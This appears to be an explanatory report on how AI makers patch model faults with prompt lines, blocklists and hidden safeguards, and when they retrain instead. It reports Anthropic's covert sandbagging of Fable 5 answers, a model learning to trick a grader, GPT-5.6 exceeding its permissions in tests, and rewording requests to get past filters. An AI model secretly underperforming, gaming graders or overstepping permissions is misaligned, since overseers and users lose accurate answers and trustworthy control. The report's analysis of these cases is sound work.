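3. Record whether each reply is an answer, a refusal, an error message or an answer from a different model.
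4. Where the app and the API differ, repeat the API requests with the app's system prompt in front of them, if the maker has published it.

The last step helps distinguish a prompt edit from a filter. If the API now behaves like the app, the prompt probably explains the difference. If it doesn't, a filter in the app is the more likely cause, although the app may also be running a different version of the model.

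| App | API | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Answers | A patch that covers only the app |
| Stops | Stops | A patch that covers both, or a model trained to refuse |
| Answers | Stops | A fallback in the app, or a patch that covers only the API |
| Answers | Answers | No block on this wording |

Repeating each question matters because the model's answers vary. Suppose it accuses Tarrick in 30% of its replies through the API and in none of 20 replies in the app. If the true rate in the app were also 30%, the chance of getting 20 replies without the accusation would be less than one in a thousand (0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008).

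Fable 5 produces the third pattern in the table. The apps fall back to an Opus model, while the API by default returns no answer, only a standard category for the refusal. The API is therefore the better place to count Fable 5's blocks.

### Who publishes what

In November 2025, Anthropic and xAI were publishing system prompts for their main chatbots, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three large Chinese developers were not, according to *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The indicator is part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

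xAI had benefited from openness even before it began publishing. Fortune reports that the company left Grok's prompt open for users to read in February 2025, which is how they found the instruction about Musk and Trump. After the May incident xAI promised to put its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could "give feedback to every prompt change", in a statement quoted by IT-Online. But the public copy lacked one of the lines that xAI blamed for the July posts. Willison pointed out that the company was updating it by hand, and recommended software that would do so whenever a new prompt went live. Without that, outsiders can see which prompts xAI chose to upload, but can't be sure what Grok was running on a particular night.

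OpenAI and Anthropic each publish some prompts and withhold others. OpenAI's coding tool Codex is open source, so anyone could read the line about goblins in its prompt. But OpenAI was not publishing the prompt for ChatGPT, which has far more users. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps but not the one for Claude Code, which contained the harmful length limit.

OpenAI has been least forthcoming about its blocklist. It did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the names, and has since discussed only two cases, Mayer's and Zittrain's. It has not said how many names are on the list, who can add one or how someone can get off it.

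### The Fable 5 safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic released Fable 5 with one safeguard that it meant to hide from users. It applied to requests for help developing the most advanced language models, such as building their training systems or designing specialised chips. Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, whose safeguards might be weaker. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the company did not want to help those most willing to break the terms.

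Unlike the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, this one did not hand the request to another model. Fable 5 would still answer, but less well than it could. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage of the system card, which lists possible methods:

- changing the prompt
- adding "steering vectors", which shift the model's internal activations while it writes
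- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of weights and leaves the rest alone

Changing the prompt is an ordinary patch. Fine-tuning is closer to a training change, although Anthropic later described the whole safeguard as a modification made while the model was running. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

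Anthropic had disclosed all this, but in a single paragraph of a 319-page document. Outsiders noticed it within hours. The critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the covert restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

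Howard objects to the restriction itself, so making the safeguard visible doesn't address the objection. Anthropic conceded the separate complaint about secrecy within two days of the launch. It apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff," and said flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice every time, and the API would return a reason.

Anthropic also explained its original choice in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could launch quickly "with very few false positives". The company told Goldman that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

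This is plausible as engineering, but no outsider could have checked the claim about false positives. In a million requests, 0.03% is 300. If 100 of those had come from people doing unrelated work, they would have received worse answers without knowing it, so a low number of complaints would not have shown that errors were rare. The safeguard could also have distorted other people's research, because someone comparing models on the restricted tasks might have recorded Fable 5's weakened answers as its best.

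Anthropic found that early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, along with apparent distress, which it tracks as a possible welfare concern. According to its own measurements, the version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

On June 11 Anthropic rewrote the relevant passage of the system card. A changelog at the front records the change, but the passage no longer lists the original methods or gives the 0.03% estimate. Anyone who wants the original wording has to rely on copies such as Willison's.

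### When secrecy helps

Secrecy makes a rule harder to evade. Someone who knows that ChatGPT blocks Zittrain's name can add his middle initial, and someone who sees every refusal can keep rewording a request until it gets through. If a safeguard secretly weakens the answer, an attacker can't tell whether the attempt has worked. That uncertainty could be useful against someone planning a weapon, who can't easily test each step. It is less useful against engineers building a language model, because they can run the code and measure the result.

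Publishing a list of names can also repeat the original harm. To explain why certain people might be on ChatGPT's list, Ars Technica had to describe the false stories about them, including the invented harassment scandal. An official list would keep drawing attention to such stories and could expose people who had asked OpenAI for privacy.

These reasons justify withholding the names and the exact boundary of a weapons classifier, but not the number of names, the date of each change or the overall error rate, which would help an attacker very little. The case for secrecy is weakest for system prompts, because determined users extract them anyway while everyone else doesn't know the rules.

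### What the law makes companies report

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply, and its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The European Commission can enforce these rules from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

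The code comes closest to covering patches. A company that signs the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the EU's AI Office a "Model Report", which contains the system prompt and describes all the company's safety measures against large-scale risks, with their limitations. The company must update the report if something materially undermines its case that those risks are acceptable. Each update needs a changelog with the reason, a version number and a date, and the AI Office must have access within five business days.

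An auditor would want much of this information, but the code doesn't require the company to publish the report. A minor prompt edit wouldn't trigger an update, and a list of blocked names probably isn't a measure against large-scale risks.

After a serious incident, the code also requires the company to tell the AI Office what it has done or intends to do in response, and later to supply an analysis of the cause. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that updates are due every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

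Draft EU guidance on a related reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, summarized in OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, lists as serious incidents death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. Most failures that lead to patches are less serious than these. A false accusation of murder might count as a violation of rights, but a teacher's blocked class list would not fit any of the categories.

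California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must report "critical safety incidents", such as a catastrophe or a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days. Brookings says the limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the report must include the nature and date of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The firm's list doesn't include a description of the fix. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

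California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before they release or modify a frontier model. A new prompt line or blocklist entry probably doesn't count as a modification, because it leaves the model unchanged. Developers must also publish changes to their general safety framework within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. But that framework describes how a company manages catastrophic risks and doesn't list the names it blocks.

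Neither law clearly requires a company to tell the public about an ordinary patch. OpenAI could have kept its name list secret under both. If Anthropic counted Fable 5's hidden safeguard as a measure against large-scale risks, the EU code might have required it to describe the safeguard to the AI Office, but not to tell the users whose answers the safeguard weakened. European privacy law may help people on a blocklist more. An entry with someone's name is presumably personal data, so that person could ask the company whether it holds one.

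### Notices, confidential review and a register

The simplest improvement is to tell users when a patch has blocked them and what kind of patch it was. They can then report mistakes, which they couldn't do with Fable 5's hidden safeguard and could hardly do with ChatGPT's unexplained error. But the maker would have to separately contact the person whose name is on a blocklist, which Turley says OpenAI never did.

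Confidential review suits rules that attackers could exploit, because reviewers can examine the exact trigger without publishing it. Anthropic has promised to share with the US government the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks, so that officials can test them independently. But government reviewers may favour too much blocking, because a government is more likely to take the blame for a cyberattack than for a programmer's interrupted work. A review should therefore measure false positives as well as missed attacks, and publish both rates.

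A register would combine these approaches. The maker would record every patch in it and show different parts to different people, as in this invented entry:

| Field | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Type and coverage | Name block, consumer app only | Everyone |
| Reason | False criminal accusation | Everyone |
| Exact trigger | "Owen Tarrick" | Tarrick and confidential reviewers |
| Owner | Head of the privacy team | Confidential reviewers |
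| Added | March 3, 2026 | Everyone |
| Harmless replies among those blocked | 41 in a sample of 50 | Everyone |
| Expires | September 3, 2026 | Everyone |

The extra work need not delay an emergency fix. An employee can fill in most of the fields in a few minutes and add the error count a week later, once the filter has stopped enough replies to sample. ChatGPT's users would have learned from the public part that a name filter existed, but not whose names it covered.

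On the expiry date, the owner would test the model without the block and then either delete the entry or renew it. The block shouldn't be removed automatically, because the model may still make the accusation. If the owner has to renew the same entry several times, the maker has good evidence that the fault is in the model and isn't going away.

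## When a patch should become a training change

The best-documented case of a patch followed by a training change involves an OpenAI chatbot that mentioned goblins too often. The fault was harmless, which may be why OpenAI was willing to explain it in detail.

### How the goblins got in

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, just after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Even a 175% rise can be hard to notice if a word is rare, since one that used to appear in one answer in 10,000 would now appear in fewer than three. OpenAI did not find the numbers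 especially alarming.

The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" had a system prompt asking for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 27 times its share. Compared with all other responses, the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins:

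(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The prompt accounted for some of the whimsy, but it didn't explain why goblins had become more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that training was the cause, so it used its coding tool Codex to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without creature words. OpenAI had meant the reward for sounding Nerdy to encourage playfulness, but found that the reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

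That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet other personalities mentioned goblins too. OpenAI therefore tracked the habit over the course of training, with and without the prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The company also describes a feedback loop. It reuses some of a model's answers as examples in later training, so a tic that earns a reward in one round can turn up in the examples for the next. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many goblins and gremlins, and the investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

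*Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a blog post, reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins fell by 3.2% in the default personality but rose about fortyfold in the Nerdy personality. If those figures are right, a company that monitored only the default personality would have noticed nothing until GPT-5.5.

### A retired personality, a prompt line and a training change

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. This was a patch because it removed a system prompt without changing the model's weights. To fix the cause, the company removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data.

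GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added the line against goblins to the prompt. The line exempts creatures that are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, adds that the line appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions for GPT-5.5 and not at all in those for earlier models.

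OpenAI added a prompt line for GPT-5.5, which it could no longer retrain in time, and changed the training for later models, contrary to one reader's accusation in the comments there that it had only treated the symptom. Its post has no figures for a model trained after the change, so it doesn't show whether the change worked. It also doesn't include how often GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins with the prompt line in place. Outsiders could measure that themselves, because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the line.

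Laboratory experiments suggest that a system prompt can weaken a trained habit without removing it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests. The trained model accepted all of them with no system prompt and 26.2% with a system prompt telling it to refuse. The original model accepted none under the same prompt.

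In another of their experiments, the instruction didn't help at all. The researchers trained the model on programming problems with a grader that could be tricked into passing wrong answers, and the model learned to trick the grader about half the time. When the prompt explicitly prohibited this, the model did it in 53.6% of its answers.

A prompt line that cuts a fault to a quarter of its original frequency can be good enough for one fault and inadequate for another. The remaining goblins would bother very few people, but the remaining false accusations against Owen Tarrick, the invented bookkeeper, would still be a serious problem.

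### New faults from retraining

Training caused both the goblins and GPT-4o's flattery. The effects of a training change meant to fix one fault can spread in the same way as those of the reward that caused the other.

Zhao and colleagues studied this spread in 120 versions of two small models. They trained each version on one habit under one system prompt, then tested whether the habit also appeared under other prompts. One of the habits, inspired by OpenAI's post, was mentioning goblins. When they trained Qwen3-4B on it under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the model mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under others.

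Habits spread more widely when the training prompt was close to the model's default manner, the one it adopts without special instructions. The correlation between a prompt's distance from that default and how well the habit stayed confined to the prompt was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. When the goblin habit was trained under a "playful mentor" prompt, which sounds much like Nerdy, it mostly stayed confined to that prompt. This suggests that the Nerdy reward alone might not have spread the habit so far, and that OpenAI's reuse of old answers as training examples caused much of the spread. But the researchers taught the habit through examples instead of rewards, and their models were far smaller than OpenAI's.

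Earlier training also affected the spread. After the researchers had taught a model about goblins under its default prompt, sycophancy taught under another prompt spread more to other prompts. The average gap between sycophancy under its training prompt and under other prompts shrank from 20.7 percentage points to 7.4. A correction that stayed narrow in one model may therefore spread in its successor, so the tests are worth repeating even when the correction hasn't changed.

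The researchers also found a way to limit the spread. While the model learns the new habit, the training software penalises it for changing its answers under the default prompt:

Training loss = error on the new behaviour + departure from the original model under the default prompt

With this penalty, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61%. In the programming experiment, a similar penalty cut the rate at which the model tricked the grader from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt, and kept most of the improvement in correct answers.

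The penalty would be useful for training a personality such as Nerdy, but much less useful for correcting a fault in the default behaviour, such as GPT-4o's flattery, because it keeps the model close to its original answers, including the flattering ones.

A training change can also alter the effect of existing prompt lines. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), researchers trained models to link pairs of unrelated behaviours. A system prompt that asked for one behaviour then produced the other in about 45% to 56% of answers, depending on the pair. Models without that training never showed the second behaviour. These links were deliberate, but a company that retrains a model could create one by accident and discover it only when an old prompt line starts causing a new behaviour.

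Prompt lines need retesting with each model. OpenAI's *model guidance* for developers warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files it reads.

### How small a training change can be

Changing the model less can reduce side effects. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes a small update to a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. The update was meant to correct mistakes such as repeating a failed step or declaring a task finished too early. In the developers' training runs, versions further from the original model scored worse on the benchmark.

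*ProbeLLM* (2026) reports that two models trained on examples of their own failures improved on similar problems. The results were best with around 150 to 200 examples, and the models' scores on a general test remained stable.

A patch can harm a model in ways that general test scores barely show. *PatchBench* (2026) tested repairs that steer a model's internal activations while it runs. One such repair lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, by only 0.07 points, but lowered its score on harmless requests resembling the repaired fault by 26.3 points. On a Gemma model, the same method lowered the two scores by 0.52 and 22 points.

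Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so these numbers don't carry over directly to training, but the lesson about testing does. If a company trains a model to stop accusing Tarrick, an academic exam is unlikely to reveal that the model now refuses to discuss fraud trials. The company needs to ask the model about the detective who shares Tarrick's name, other bookkeepers and real fraud convictions.

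With enough work, training can apparently remove a serious fault. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The two models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this result which training change was responsible. OpenAI is right to keep monitoring for this behaviour, because a score of zero on a test doesn't rule out rare failures in use.

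### A learned prefix

Some fixes, such as a learned prefix, fall between a prompt edit and a full training change. A learned prefix works somewhat like a system prompt written in numbers.

A language model converts each fragment of text into a list of numbers before processing it. Instead of writing an instruction, a developer can have training software search for lists of numbers that make safe answers more likely when placed in front of the user's text. The model's weights stay the same, so the prefix is a patch even though it takes training to make one. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, make a prefix as long as 50 text fragments in three steps:

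1. They collect answers from a safer model to prompts that cause trouble.
2. They adjust the prefix until the faulty model tends to reproduce those answers.
3. They pair the safer model's answers with the faulty model's, keep the pairs with a clear difference in safety, and adjust the prefix to favour the safer answer in each.

The test used prompts known to provoke toxic text, with 25 answers to each. Without a fix, Llama-2-7B gave at least one toxic answer to 99.2% of the prompts. The instruction "Generate safe responses" reduced this to 83.1%, and the prefix to 12.5%. The prefix was less effective on Llama-3-8B, where the rate fell from 98.3% to 45.8%. The text also became less natural. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another model, rose from 8.0 to 14.4 on Llama-3-8B.

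Training the prefix took about 1.7 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour), compared with about 96 to make the safer model whose answers it copies. A developer without a safer model would still have to make one first. The prefix saves computing time for a company that already has one and wants to repair several older models, or customers' copies of them. The safer model can come from a different family than the model being repaired. The prefix takes up 4.7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the full model.

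Prefixes combine badly. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, a prefix against toxicity left 43% of prompts with at least one toxic answer. Arif and colleagues then tried to add protection against gender bias:

| Method of combining the two fixes | Prompts with a toxic answer |
|---|---|
| Toxicity prefix alone | 43% |
| Train one prefix on toxicity, then on bias, with reminders of the first task | 58% |
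| Train a second prefix and place it after the first, with reminders | 83% |
| Average two separate prefixes | 100% |

A company that released a new prefix for every incident would soon undo its earlier fixes. Prefixes are also harder to review than prompt lines because they are lists of numbers, so nobody can read one and guess at its purpose as they could with the line about goblins.

### Model editing and unlearning

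Model editing changes selected weights directly, usually to replace one fact with another. It could fix an error such as a wrong date of birth, but the changed weights may also affect other answers.

A good model edit can cover wordings that nobody listed, which a string filter can't do. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a method for repairing models that write code. The repaired models solved 64.7% of problems in the original wording and 70.9% when the same problems were rewritten as terse lists of requirements. The new wording wasn't simply easier, since unrepaired models did worse with it. The repairs hurt performance on other problems more in a small model than in larger ones.

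Some faults have no single location to edit. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) examines models that solve a problem but fail when it is reworded without changing its meaning. Retraining a few layers of a Llama model fixed 11.3% of these failures, and steering fixed 12.2% at best. Editing a Qwen model made it slightly worse, and most of the edited samples produced malformed output.

The main danger has come from editing the same model repeatedly. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), Llama models produced nonsense such as random punctuation after 100 medical edits with an older method, MEMIT, but kept most of their general abilities with a newer one, AlphaEdit. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025), most methods' success fell to nearly zero after successive edits about changes to programming tools, and the models also got worse at unrelated programming tasks.

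More recent methods hold up through many more edits, at least in their developers' tests. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that three methods kept a Llama model largely stable through as many as 30,000 edits, while others degraded quickly. But the results depend heavily on the test. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) introduced MOSE and found that it preserved general abilities over thousands of edits. Eight months later, in *ManiEdit* (2026), MOSE had collapsed by 500 edits, while the paper's own method stayed within one or two points of the original model. The later test inserted free text, which is probably harder than replacing single facts. A company shouldn't rely on either result until it has tried the method on its own model with the kind of correction it needs.

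Editing can also have side effects that nobody thought to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes software that looks for differences between a model's answers before and after a change. An edited model had become more willing to endorse harmful actions, brought up politics, and answered some questions as if filling in a survey, even though its scores on a set of personality measures had barely changed.

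Tests with the same software showed that a model treated with unlearning left blanks, gave vague answers and made things up more often. Making things up is especially bad for someone like Tarrick, whose supposed conviction was itself made up.

### Signs that a fault belongs in training

A patch is probably no longer enough when the harmful answer keeps returning after users reword the question, as happened with Google's liver-test summaries. If many rewordings still get through, adding more phrases to the blocklist will do little to fix the fault.

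If a patch harms innocent users, that is another reason to move the fix into training, though the company should first try a narrower patch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier. A block on a common name can't be narrowed much, so training is more attractive in that case.

Knowing the cause makes a training change cheaper and safer. If OpenAI had trained its model against the word "goblin" before tracing the goblin metaphors to a reward, the model might have switched to imps, because the reward would still have favoured that sort of metaphor. Once the company knew about the reward, it could remove it. When the cause is unknown, it is often better to keep the patch and spend the money on finding the cause.

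A training change costs least just before a planned training run, because the company will be paying for the run and its tests anyway. OpenAI missed that opportunity with GPT-5.5. It had first counted mentions of goblins in an internal check months earlier, but didn't look for the source until they became a nuisance. Reviewing every active patch before each run would help, even if staff could investigate only a few of the underlying faults.

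### Rules that should stay outside the model

Legal and local rules usually belong outside the weights. A court order may apply in only one of the many countries where a model is used. The company can apply a filter in that country alone and delete it if an appeal succeeds. A school may also want restrictions that the model's other customers would not.

Rules that change often should also stay outside the model's weights. Product names like those in the Claude apps' system prompt would go out of date between training runs if they were only in the weights.

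Training can't guarantee that a model will always follow a rule. For example, the Codex instructions forbid GPT-5.5 from using "destructive commands", such as one that discards a programmer's uncommitted work, unless the user has clearly asked for them. Further training might make violations very rare, but a program that intercepts these commands and asks the user to confirm could prevent violations altogether, provided the model has no other way to run the commands. False accusations have no fixed wording, so a rule against them will sometimes be broken wherever the company puts it.

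Some faults need both a patch and a training change. A model can repeat a false murder accusation in many different wordings, which is a reason to change the training. The accusation is also serious enough that the company should keep checking the model's answers after training has made it rare.

### When retraining pays for itself

A simple calculation can help when the signs conflict. Suppose a patch costs a company $5,000 a week in wrongly blocked requests, missed faults and staff time. A training change would cost $200,000 and reduce the weekly cost to $1,000, because some errors would remain. The company recovers its money after:

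Cost of the training change ÷ (weekly cost before − weekly cost after)

$200,000 ÷ ($5,000 − $1,000) = 50 weeks

If it can add the change to a training run that it has already planned, the extra cost might be only $20,000. The change then pays for itself in 5 weeks. All these figures are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on timing and on what the company counts:

| Situation | Cost of the change | Weekly saving | Weeks to recover the cost |
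|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training change | $200,000 | $4,000 | 50 |
| Added to a planned run | $20,000 | $4,000 | 5 |
| Separate, but causes a new fault costing $2,000 a week | $200,000 | $2,000 | 100 |
| Added to a planned run, with the same new fault | $20,000 | $2,000 | 10 |
| Separate, and also ends $4,000 a week in losses to outsiders | $200,000 | $8,000 | 25 |

The last row matters for name filters. If a filter blocks a student's name and the model can't sort a class list, the teacher loses time, but OpenAI doesn't bear that loss. A company that considers only the effects on itself will therefore keep some patches longer than it should.

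The payback period starts when the new model goes into service, because the company pays for the patch until then under either option. A separate change that takes 50 weeks to pay off is a poor investment if the company plans to replace the model in 26 weeks, unless the next model benefits too. Removing a bad reward can help every later model trained by the same process. Editing one model's weights helps its successor only if the company builds the successor from the edited version.

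The calculation works best for nuisances such as goblins. It is a poor guide when a fault could lead someone to stop taking their medication, because the weekly average can look small until somebody dies. The company should then consider withdrawing the model while it works on the repair, whatever the number of weeks.

Even for a nuisance, the company gets the full saving only if it removes the patch. Suppose it retrains the model but keeps the old filter out of caution, and the filter still costs $3,000 a week in blocked requests and upkeep. Adding the $1,000 in remaining errors brings the weekly cost to $4,000, only $1,000 less than before. The separate training change would take 200 weeks to pay for itself.
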